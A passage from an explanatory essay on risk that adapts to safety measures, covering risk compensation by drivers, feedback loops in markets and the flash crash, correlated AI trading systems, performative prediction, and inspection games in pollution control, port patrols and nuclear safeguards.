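The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim about risk compensation in 1975. From the mid-1960s, American regulators had required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman modelled drivers as accepting danger in exchange for "driving intensity", such as speed and thrills. Safer cars reduce the danger that comes with a given intensity, so drivers choose to drive more intensely. The model did not determine how much more.

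Peltzman used accident records from before the auto safety rules to project what would have happened without them, allowing for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. The actual death rate was no lower than projected. Deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and accidents that damaged property had increased. The result Peltzman was most confident in, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

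If that projection left out something else that made American roads more dangerous after 1965, the rules would look useless even if they worked. Later researchers got different answers by changing the data and the model. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added factors such as truck traffic and car weight. They found some offsetting behaviour, but far too little to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an offset large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely.

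The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, so a safety device has no lasting effect unless it changes the target. Supporters cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while the roads felt dangerous, then returned to their old level within about a year. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they are worried, but weaker evidence for a fixed target, which the theory gives no way to measure.

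### Taxis in Munich, cars in Ohio

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory on taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so that the driver can still steer. Random assignment matters here because people who choose ABS may already drive differently. The researchers collected crash data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

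The taxis with ABS had slightly more crashes, although the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more conflicts with other traffic. This riskier driving seems to have offset much of the brakes' safety benefit. But a non-significant difference in one taxi fleet cannot show that it offset all of the benefit, because the result is also consistent with a modest net benefit or a modest net harm.

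Ordinary motorists may not know their brakes as well as taxi drivers, who spend all day at the wheel. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured car speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways, filmed the licence plates, and used vehicle records to identify the cars with ABS. Cars with ABS were a little faster at every site, but the difference was never significant. In a related telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS. Drivers who don't know they have ABS would find it hard to compensate for it unless they can feel the difference.

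The Ohio team concluded that drivers do not adapt to ABS in real-world driving. Its data on speeds on divided highways in daylight cannot support such a broad conclusion, since the Munich drivers also changed how they took corners and held their lanes. The team did have good reason to look for adaptation, because an earlier analysis of US crashes had found that cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. By 2000, an analysis of newer cars had found that ABS seemed to help with most types of crash, including those off the road.

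Some of the risk may move even if the driver with the new brakes drives the same way as before. In crash records from five American states, Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads a car with ABS was 32% less likely to run into the car ahead, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Stopping sooner can help explain the increase in rear impacts, because the car behind may not have ABS.

### Seat belts

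Experiments on seat belts have found some compensation. In a Dutch study that Vrolix describes, people who did not normally wear a belt drove faster on a motorway when the researchers made them wear one. Several population studies seemed to find the consequences of such compensation. After Britain's 1983 seat-belt law, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They cautioned that other causes might explain the rise.

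Cohen and Einav had better data for separating these explanations. They had figures on belt use and the start date of each belt law for all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths can make belts appear to cause deaths that bad roads cause. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that came from the laws, which states passed in different years. This works if the timing of a law affects deaths only through belt use.

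They estimated that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year, and found no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. They could reproduce some of the earlier evidence of compensation only when they did not correct for the reasons people choose to wear belts.

Their result still leaves room for some compensation. They estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government had expected 5,536. Either the government was too optimistic, or drivers with belts took some extra risks that mainly endangered people in cars. Counting deaths outside cars would not distinguish between these explanations.

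The basic finding that seat belt laws save lives has held up well. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original estimates, added data up to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. They found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt are associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars, according to FORRT's entry on *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* in its atlas of replications.

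Overall, the evidence suggests that drivers on ordinary roads do not fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. They partly offset them in some settings, probably more when they notice the safeguard and have something to gain from taking more risks. Racing drivers have a great deal to gain, and *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The response also varies among drivers. In Israeli police records, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* links safety systems to more speeding tickets, but only for drivers who also had parking tickets. Those drivers might have sped anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial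 would provide.

A regulator can measure the 0.5 in the earlier calculation in a crash laboratory, but estimating the 1.4 requires data from actual driving. Part of that effect may appear in the records of people who never had the device.

### The bridge that pedestrians shook

A driver who compensates mostly reacts to their own car. In a crowd or a market, people also react to the effects of each other's reactions. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, call a risk endogenous if the shocks arise and grow inside the system, and exogenous if they come from outside it. Their opening example is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London.

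When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, thousands of people walked onto it, and it swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. The operators closed it for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways about once a second, which was the frequency that made the bridge sway. If a thousand people walk independently, their pushes mostly cancel, and the chance that they all fall into step is practically zero. But when the deck moves, they all shift their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which moves the deck further and makes them shift again. Danielsson and Shin put the probability that people walk in step at close to one, given a gust of wind and enough people on the bridge.

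In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then increased sharply when ten more joined them. An engineer could have tested the bridge with 100 people and found nothing wrong. The chemical reactor's two shutdown channels shared a power supply that somebody could find on a drawing, but the bridge had no shared cause until the pedestrians' reactions created one.

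### When every firm has the same risk limit

Banks often limit their risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the estimate goes above the limit, the bank has to sell. Suppose fifty firms each hold £100 million of the same shares, and each has a limit of £3 million. Their models put a bad day's fall at 3%, so every firm is exactly at its limit. With invented but plausible reactions, this is what can happen:

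1. Bad news lowers the share price by 5%, leaving each firm with £95 million of shares.
2. The models take in the recent fall and raise their estimate of a bad day to 4%. Each firm could now lose £3.8 million, which is over the limit.
3. Each firm cuts its holding to £75 million by selling £20 million of shares. Together they sell £1 billion.
4. These sales push the price down another 4%. Each holding is now worth £72 million, and the models raise a bad day to 5%. The limit allows only £60 million, so each firm sells another £12 million.

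If the second round of sales moves the price in proportion, the price drops a further 2.4%. It is now down 11%, though the bad news accounted for only 5%, and the firms may have to sell again. If only one firm had faced the limit, its £20 million of sales would have moved the price by less than a tenth of a percent, and the limit would have protected it as intended. But when all fifty firms obey the limit at every step, they have to sell together.

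Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where the bets do not affect the wheel, and say that a market in crisis is more like poker. They accept that treating a market like roulette does little harm when it is calm or traders hold varied positions. But most of the data come from calm periods, and a risk limit matters most in a crisis.

The American stock market crash of October 1987 had a similar loop. Around $100 billion of investments followed portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as their prices fall. The market fell about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. The strategy required about $12 billion of sales over those days, but investors had sold only about $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to come when the market opened on Monday. Portfolio insurance covered only around 3% of the market's value, though Danielsson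 and Shin think that informal versions of it added to the selling pressure.

British regulators have loosened a safety target to avoid this kind of loop. Life insurers normally had to show that they would remain solvent if the market fell by a further 25%. Insurers that failed the test would have had to sell shares, so the authorities suspended it for several weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and weakened it in 2002 when shares fell again. But insurers who expect the test to get easier in a crisis have less reason to prepare for one.

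These episodes show that adding up the risk of each firm, with the others held fixed, can badly understate the risk of the whole market. It does not follow that markets would be safer without risk limits. Firms without them might borrow more and fail more often, and we cannot rerun 1987 to check.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The collapse started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every regular trade in the main E-mini contract that day and on the three days before, using records that identified each buyer's and seller's account.

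At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Under a rule like this, if other traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though there are no new buyers.

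By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and then recovered. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

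Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same in the panic as on the previous three days. Many people had suspected that these traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, had changed their behaviour. The high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, against a planned sale of 75,000, so they could absorb ordinary selling but not this much.

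A supervisor who had examined the high-frequency programs on 5 May would therefore have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash. The danger arose when that behaviour coincided with a very large seller and too few other buyers. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand use the flash crash in *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices* as an example of an extreme event that a market generates internally. The crash is a less pure example than the fifty firms because one company's decision to sell set it off.

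### AI systems that trade alike

Traders can end up with the same trades without coordinating. In the 1990s the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made large profits by buying one asset and betting against a closely related one. Its success attracted imitators, whose trades narrowed the profit margins, so many funds borrowed more to maintain their returns. When some of them began to unwind these trades in 1998, prices moved against everyone else who held the same trades, and lenders' demands for cash forced more funds to sell.

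AI trading systems could produce this crowding more quickly. Firms may train their systems on the same price history or adapt them from the same underlying model, and similar systems may place similar orders after the same news. Suppose twenty firms each use a system that sells heavily on one day in 100. The chance that all twenty sell heavily on a given day is 1 in 10⁴⁰ if the systems are independent, but 1 in 100 if they are identical and receive the same data. Each firm's own tests would show a 1% chance of heavy selling in both cases.

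Real systems will fall somewhere in between, because firms have different data, clients and limits. A supervisor could estimate how alike the systems are by running the same simulated price fall through all of them and comparing the orders they produce. Each firm might still do best, by its own measures, to switch to the most accurate system available. If they all switch to the same one, the average firm's model improves but the market becomes more fragile.

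### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a general mathematical model of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case Z. The average loss on the data that the model itself brings about is the performative risk:

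PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the model's answers and the cases it receives, just as changing the design d in the warehouse example also changed the burglar's response, a*(d).

Many firms deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to those data, and repeat. A model is at a stable point if this procedure gives the same model back. In symbols, θₛ is stable if

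θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θₛ).

"Arg min" means the value of θ that makes the loss smallest. The data stay fixed at D(θₛ) while θ varies, so a stable model has the smallest loss on the data that result from its own use. A different model might have a smaller loss still, measured on the data that would result from using it instead.

Suppose a bank forecasts a single default rate, θ, for a group of borrowers. At the lowest interest rate 4% of them would default, and every percentage point on the forecast raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to defaults:

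default rate = 0.04 + 0.5θ.

The bank first forecasts that 4% of borrowers will default, and 6% do. It retrains its model and forecasts 6%, but 7% default. After the next retraining, it forecasts 7% and 7.5% default. The figures keep approaching 8%, where the forecast equals the default rate it produces. At that point the model is accurate and retraining no longer changes it, but twice as many people default as would have at the lowest interest rate.

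If the bank measures loss by squared error, the stable forecast has an average loss of 0.0736. A forecast of zero would be wrong by four percentage points, but its average loss would be 0.04 because fewer people would default and the outcomes would be easier to predict. Zero is therefore the performative optimum, the forecast with the lowest performative risk.

Here the optimum also gives the fewest defaults, but this is not always so. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, which matches the true chance it produces. Forecasting 83% pushes the true chance up to 77% and gives the lowest loss, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If heads meant that a borrower defaulted, the model with the lower loss would cause more defaults, so a low loss limits harm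 only if the loss function measures harm.

Sometimes there is no stable point. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and all use it otherwise. A forecast of a jam empties the road, so the retrained model forecasts clear traffic. Everybody then drives there and causes a jam. Retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever, and each is wrong because drivers respond to it, just as the attack rankings were wrong because the attacker read them.

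Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the bank example, a response of half a point for each point of forecast is weak enough, while a response of more than one point would drive the forecasts ever further from the stable point. They also prove that, under similar conditions, a weak response keeps the stable point close to the optimum. This supports retraining, which many firms already do. But "close" refers to the model's settings, and the outcomes can still differ widely. The bank's two forecasts are only eight percentage points apart, yet one leads to twice as many defaults as the other.

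A safety regulator could make the bank's mistake by treating a steady record as evidence of a fixed risk. If the regulator requires only that forecasts match outcomes, the bank passes with its forecast of 8%. If the regulator instead caps defaults at 5%, the bank fails, and a more accurate model will not help. To meet the cap, the bank would have to set interest rates as if no more than 2% of its borrowers would default, knowing that 5% will.

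## How much risk remains when both sides choose well?

In Cox's two-level calculation, the defender picks the design that does best against the attacker's best response. This suits a defender who builds something fixed, such as a wall. But an inspector can change plans every week, so the inspector and the people under inspection keep reacting to each other. Working out where this settles requires game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. The risk often settles above zero, and some of the obvious ways to reduce it have no effect.

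### An inspector and a factory

Each week a factory either treats its chemical waste or dumps it in a river, and an environmental agency either inspects the factory or stays away. Neither knows what the other has decided. An inspection costs the agency £1,000 and always catches dumping in time to prevent any damage. Dumping that the agency misses does £50,000 of damage, which the agency counts as its own loss. The factory gains £10,000 if it dumps unnoticed and loses £90,000 if the agency catches it. In thousands of pounds, the outcomes are:

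| | Factory complies | Factory dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inspects | agency −1, factory 0 | agency −1, factory −90 |
| Agency stays away | agency 0, factory 0 | agency −50, factory +10 |

If the factory always complies, the agency does best to stop inspecting. The factory then does best to dump, which brings the inspectors back and makes the factory comply again. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one side always gains by changing. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither a reason to change.

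Let p be the probability of an inspection and q the probability of dumping. An inspection costs the agency 1 whatever the factory does, while staying away costs it 50q on average. The agency is willing to do sometimes one and sometimes the other only if these are equal:

50q = 1, so q = 0.02.

The factory gets 0 if it complies. If it dumps, it expects 10(1 − p) − 90p, which is 10 − 100p. It is willing to mix only if

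10 − 100p = 0, so p = 0.1.

The agency therefore inspects in 10% of weeks and the factory dumps in 2%. These rates can hold without anyone choosing at random. If the agency oversees 1,000 such factories and a changing group of 20 dumps each week, it still faces a 2% chance of dumping at each factory.

On average the agency loses £1,000 a week, made up of £100 for inspections and £900 for the dumping it misses (0.02 × 0.9 × £50,000). Inspecting every week would also cost £1,000 and would stop the dumping. But the factory knows that an agency that inspected every week and never found anything would want to save the money.

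### Why a heavier fine leaves violations at 2%

Suppose the government raises the fine so that the factory loses £190,000 if the agency catches it. The factory's expected gain from dumping is now 10(1 − p) − 190p, which is zero when p is 5%. The agency's figures have not changed, so 50q still has to equal 1 and violations stay at 2%. Inspections fall by half, so the share of weeks with undetected dumping rises slightly, from 1.8% to 1.9%.

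The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) derived this result in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, using drivers and traffic police. He accepts that a heavier penalty probably reduces violations in the short run. In the factory example, at the old inspection rate of 10%, the factory would now lose £10,000 on average each time it dumped, so it stops. The agency then finds nothing, cuts its inspections below 5%, and the dumping starts again. In his model, rewards for good behaviour have no lasting effect either, because they also give the police a reason to enforce less.

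Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain this way, but a driver who treats the police this way, or a legislator who treats drivers this way, ignores that the other side is also choosing.

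q equals the cost of an inspection divided by the damage from a missed violation. If q is 2% and a regulator's target is 1%, a cheap sensor that halves the cost of an inspection will meet the target. Doubling the fine will not, because q does not depend on the fine.

### Announcing the inspection rate

If the agency announces that it will inspect in 11% of weeks and binds itself to do so, dumping would lose the factory an average of £1,000 a week (10 × 0.89 − 90 × 0.11 = −1, in thousands of pounds), so the factory complies every week. The agency pays £110 a week for inspections and nothing for damage.

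The inspection rate has risen by only one percentage point. The dumping ended because the agency no longer cuts inspections when the factory behaves. Game theorists call this commitment, and the side that commits is the leader. The mathematician Michael Maschler studied inspectors as leaders in the 1960s, and von Stengel (2014) extends the analysis in *Recursive Inspection Games*. He proves that in games of this type the leader does best to commit to the old equilibrium rate, here exactly 10%. The factory then does equally well whether it dumps or complies, but it complies because the agency could otherwise make dumping the worse choice by raising the rate slightly.

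| | Inspections | Violations | Agency's average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, factory risks £90,000 | 10% | 2% | £1,000 |
| No commitment, factory risks £190,000 | 5% | 2% | £1,000 |
| Commitment, factory risks £90,000 | 11% | 0 | £110 |
| Commitment, factory risks £190,000 | 6% | 0 | £60 |

Once the agency can commit, a heavier fine is useful again. Violations are already at zero, but the heavier fine lets the agency keep them there with about half as many inspections.

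### What the zero depends on

The promise is hard to keep. After a year, the agency has paid for about six factory visits that found nothing, and a finance ministry would have a reasonable case for cutting them. If the factory expects the cut, it will start dumping again. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a "roulette wheel" or another randomising device whose probabilities outsiders can verify. A statutory inspection rate with its own budget would serve a similar purpose.

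The factory also has to know about the commitment. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested a version of this problem with 675 people in *Opening the Black Box*. In each group of three, one person could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That person saw the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another member had chosen. When a person rather than a computer had set the penalty, the enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties. The potential takers did not anticipate this and, on average, guessed about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty. Extra detection cannot deter people who do not expect it, though it may still catch them.

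A limited number of inspections creates another risk, because the factory can count visits and dump undetected once none are left. Suppose the agency can make one inspection in twelve months, and the factory wants to dump once. With the same gain and loss as before, von Stengel's solution gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 21 chance of the inspection and December a 10 in 21 chance. Even if the agency commits to this plan, the factory complies only until the inspection has taken place, then dumps the following month. This happens in 52% of years. Two inspections would reduce it to 22%, and three to 7%.

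The agency must also know how much the factory gains from an undetected dump. If the gain is £15,000 instead of £10,000, the agency must inspect at a rate of 14.3% to deter dumping. At 11%, the factory dumps every week and the agency's cost jumps from £110 to about £44,600. A small error in one estimate moves the risk from zero to nearly the worst possible, whereas in the shutdown channels a somewhat worse component made the system somewhat worse.

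More frequent inspections can make up for unreliable detection, up to a point. If an inspection finds only half of all dumping, the agency has to inspect twice as often. If it finds less than 10%, even weekly inspections will not deter the factory. False accusations complicate matters further, but *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that announcing the procedure in advance still leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

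### Several targets and one patrol

An attacker-defender model applies the same reasoning to an attacker who can choose where to strike. Suppose one patrol boat guards both a ferry terminal and a fuel dock. A successful attack would do 100 units of damage at the terminal and 50 at the dock, but an attack fails if the boat is at the target. The attacker has watched for weeks and knows how often the boat is at each place, but not where it will be today.

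If the boat never leaves the terminal, the attacker hits the dock and does 50 units of damage. If it divides its time equally, the attacker prefers the terminal, and the expected damage is again 50. Let x be the share of time the boat spends at the terminal. An attack there does 100(1 − x) units of damage on average, and an attack on the dock does 50x. The defender does best by making the two equal, which gives x = 2/3 and an expected damage of about 33 at either place.

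The harbour can therefore use the expected damage if somebody attacks as its safety target. Reducing that damage to 20 requires a boat at the terminal 80% of the time and at the dock 60% of the time, or 1.4 boats in total. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the probability of an attack. The harbour still needs to know what each site is worth and how well a patrol protects it, and the figure doesn't include the benefit of deterring attackers altogether.

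The US Coast Guard has used a much larger model of this kind, called PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011 (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012). Hired risk analysts gave each target a value based on economic damage and loss of life. The software lists the routes a boat could complete in the time available and what the crew could do at each stop, since a longer stop gives more protection than a drive past. It then calculates how often to use each route and draws the schedules at random.

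The researchers first wanted the boats to travel freely between individual targets. That would have meant estimating travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the crews felt micromanaged. Grouping nearby targets into nine patrol areas solved both problems. Later a user complained that the schedules weren't random, since one area kept coming up. The boats went there often because it was worth far more than the areas they rarely visited.

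The Coast Guard evaluated PROTECT by comparing patrols before and after its introduction. Before, patrols regularly dipped on one day of the week and peaked on another, and valuable targets did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, the dip disappeared and the valuable targets got steady attention. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before. These changes required no extra boats.

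The patrol records are good evidence that the schedules became harder to predict, but the evidence that risk fell is weaker. The crews received new guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so any improvement cannot be attributed to the software alone, and more reports of illicit activity could come from more watchful crews. Terrorist attacks on ports are also so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence of lower risk. The Coast Guard was satisfied, and by 2016 it was using the system in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). A related system, which Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, began to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007.

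### When the defender does not know the payoffs

One option is the robust optimisation that Brown and Cox recommended for the two ports, which needs a list of possible opponents but no probabilities for them. Another is adversarial risk analysis, which gives each opponent a probability. The defender works out how each opponent would respond to a given policy, averages the losses using those probabilities, and repeats the calculation for the next policy. The chance of an attack is therefore a result of the calculation and changes with the policy.

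The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the environmental agency has to set one inspection rate for a factory it knows little about. There is a 90% chance that undetected dumping is worth £10,000 to the factory, a 9% chance it is worth £20,000, and a 1% chance it is worth £1 million, perhaps because the factory would otherwise close. In all three cases, the factory loses £90,000 if the agency catches it dumping.

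| Inspection rate | Who dumps | Average weekly cost | Worst-case weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | the £20,000 and £1 million factories | £4,560 | £44,610 |
| 19% | only the £1 million factory | £595 | £40,690 |
| 92% | nobody | £920 | £920 |

Adversarial risk analysis gives 19%, which has the lowest average cost, while robust optimisation gives 92%, which has the lowest worst-case cost. Adversarial risk analysis would also give 92% if the chance that a desperate factory exists were about 2% instead of 1%, and it is hard to imagine what evidence an agency could use to distinguish the two. Robust optimisation doesn't need that probability, but the agency still has to decide which factories belong on the list, and one extreme case can determine the whole policy.

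Both methods support an inspection rate well above 11%. Raising it from 11% to 19% costs £80 a week and removes most of the danger from underestimating the factory's gain. A generous margin is easy to justify when inspections are this cheap compared with the damage.

Adversarial risk analysis is even harder if the opponent is also thinking about the defender. The analyst then needs probabilities for what the opponent believes about the defender's plans, and perhaps for what the opponent thinks the defender believes. The analyst has to stop at some level of this reasoning, and there is no general rule for choosing which one.

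### Opponents who do not calculate

An obvious objection to all these models is that few criminals do such calculations, so real people will not behave as the models predict. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the result about penalties in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. In a laboratory in Leipzig, 196 people played an inspection game for money. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to check whether a given player had stolen. Each person played 15 rounds with a light penalty and 15 with a heavy one, and the order varied between players.

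With the payoffs in the experiment, the theory predicted theft half the time under either penalty. It predicted that the heavier penalty would cut inspections from 83% to 20%. Inspections fell by less than predicted and stayed above 20%, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational.

This is good evidence against using the equilibrium to predict what people will do over a few dozen decisions. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because Tsebelis also expects violations to fall at first, and 15 rounds may be too few for inspectors to relax fully. Rauhut and Junker note that some field studies find that punishment affects crime, while others find no effect.

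Other critics object to the model's structure. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, argues that the payoffs are not independent of one another. For example, if the environmental agency could keep £50,000 of each fine, catching a violation would be worth £100,000 more to it than missing one, and the equilibrium rate of dumping would fall from 2% to 1%. A heavier fine would then reduce violations if it also increased the amount the agency kept. Tsebelis had replied to earlier critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two further models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one in which they have more options. Penalties did not affect crime in either. He also compared these with rival models that reach different conclusions, so the result depends on the assumptions.

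The harbour patrol is much less vulnerable to this objection than the factory inspections. With the boat at the terminal two thirds of the time, the expected damage from an attack is 33 whichever target the attacker picks, so a foolish or confused attacker does no more harm than a clever one. The boat physically stops some attacks, whereas the committed inspector relies on deterrence, which works only if the factory decides that dumping is not worthwhile. If the factory dumps in 2% of weeks out of carelessness or spite, the agency's weekly cost rises from £110 back to £1,000, which cancels the whole benefit of commitment.

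PROTECT assumes that attackers make mistakes, but that large mistakes are rarer than small ones, with a number, λ, setting how much rarer. At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows the attacker gets closer to always picking the best one. On the Boston model's scale, where the attacker's payoffs run from −5 to 10, an attacker with λ = 1.5 is about 4.5 times as likely to choose one target as another worth one point less. At λ = 4 the ratio is about 55.

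Nobody could measure λ for terrorists, so the researchers took a range from 0.5 to 4, partly on the advice of Coast Guard experts, and chose 1.5, the value that gave the best average result against attackers across that range. In simulations, the plan built on λ = 1.5 did better over the range than a plan built for a perfectly rational attacker. It also held up better when crews failed to follow the schedule exactly. A plan for a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets tied as the weakest, as in the harbour example, so any slip exposes one of them. If the boat in that example spends 57% of its time at the terminal instead of 67%, an attacker who notices can do 43 units of damage instead of 33. However, the simulated attackers all followed the λ formula, so these tests cannot show whether real ones would.

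### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with a strategic safety target for decades. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. They do not try to estimate a failure rate for governments. According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb without judging whether the state intends to take any of them.

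The target concerns what the inspectors would detect. It starts from the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA combines this with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
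|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times are based on the assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. This worst-case assumption is similar to those used in robust optimisation, and it means inspectors do not have to guess how far a secret programme has got. These times determine how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. A yearly check might catch the loss of low-enriched uranium in time, but would probably come far too late for plutonium metal.

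The third part of the target is a detection probability. For each state, the IAEA sets performance targets, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, and then chooses inspections to meet them. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. The state could get 8 kg by emptying four of them. Inspectors who open 16 containers at random would have a 51% chance of finding at least one empty one, and they would have to open 44 to reach 90%.

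A state that knows this can take 80 grams from every container instead. All 100 containers are still there and nearly full, so only a measurement accurate enough to detect a 4% shortfall will reveal the loss. The glossary therefore distinguishes "abrupt" diversion, in a single action, from "protracted" diversion, in many small amounts, and inspectors use different checks for each. A detection probability applies only to the diversion method the analyst assumed, so the analyst has to look for the method that inspectors are least likely to detect.

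As with the factory, the detection probability needed to deter a state depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. If it would gain as much from a secret bomb as it would lose if inspectors caught it, the probability must be more than 50%. If the gain is nine times the loss, the probability must be more than 90%. The inspectors control the detection probability, but the loss depends largely on how other governments would react.

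Safeguards have some features of commitment. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) finds that leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it, applies naturally to inspections. The IAEA works under formal agreements with each state but keeps its annual plan of activities internal, much as the Coast Guard could publish its method without publishing tomorrow's route.

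Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed criteria that set the frequency and intensity of checks by type of facility and material, regardless of the state. It has since moved towards a separate approach for each state. Where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in a country, it can reduce some routine checks. In the factory game, dumping returned because the inspector eased off when everyone was behaving. The comparison is imperfect because these states have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. But a state that plans to cheat ten years from now still has a reason to qualify for fewer checks first.

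The results also apply only to what inspectors are allowed to check. For 2024, the agency concluded that the safeguarded material and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. All three can pass every inspection and still make weapons from other material, because their agreements cover only specified items.

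## Where does the line between engineered and strategic risk blur?

Many engineered hazards are partly strategic, and some strategic risks have a part that an engineer can remove. A technician measuring exhaust gas has less reason than a nuclear inspector to suspect that something is being hidden, because nitrogen oxides form in a hot engine whether or not anybody is watching. But the company that designed the engine and wrote its software wants it to pass the test, so it may also be hiding something.

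### Cars that recognised the test

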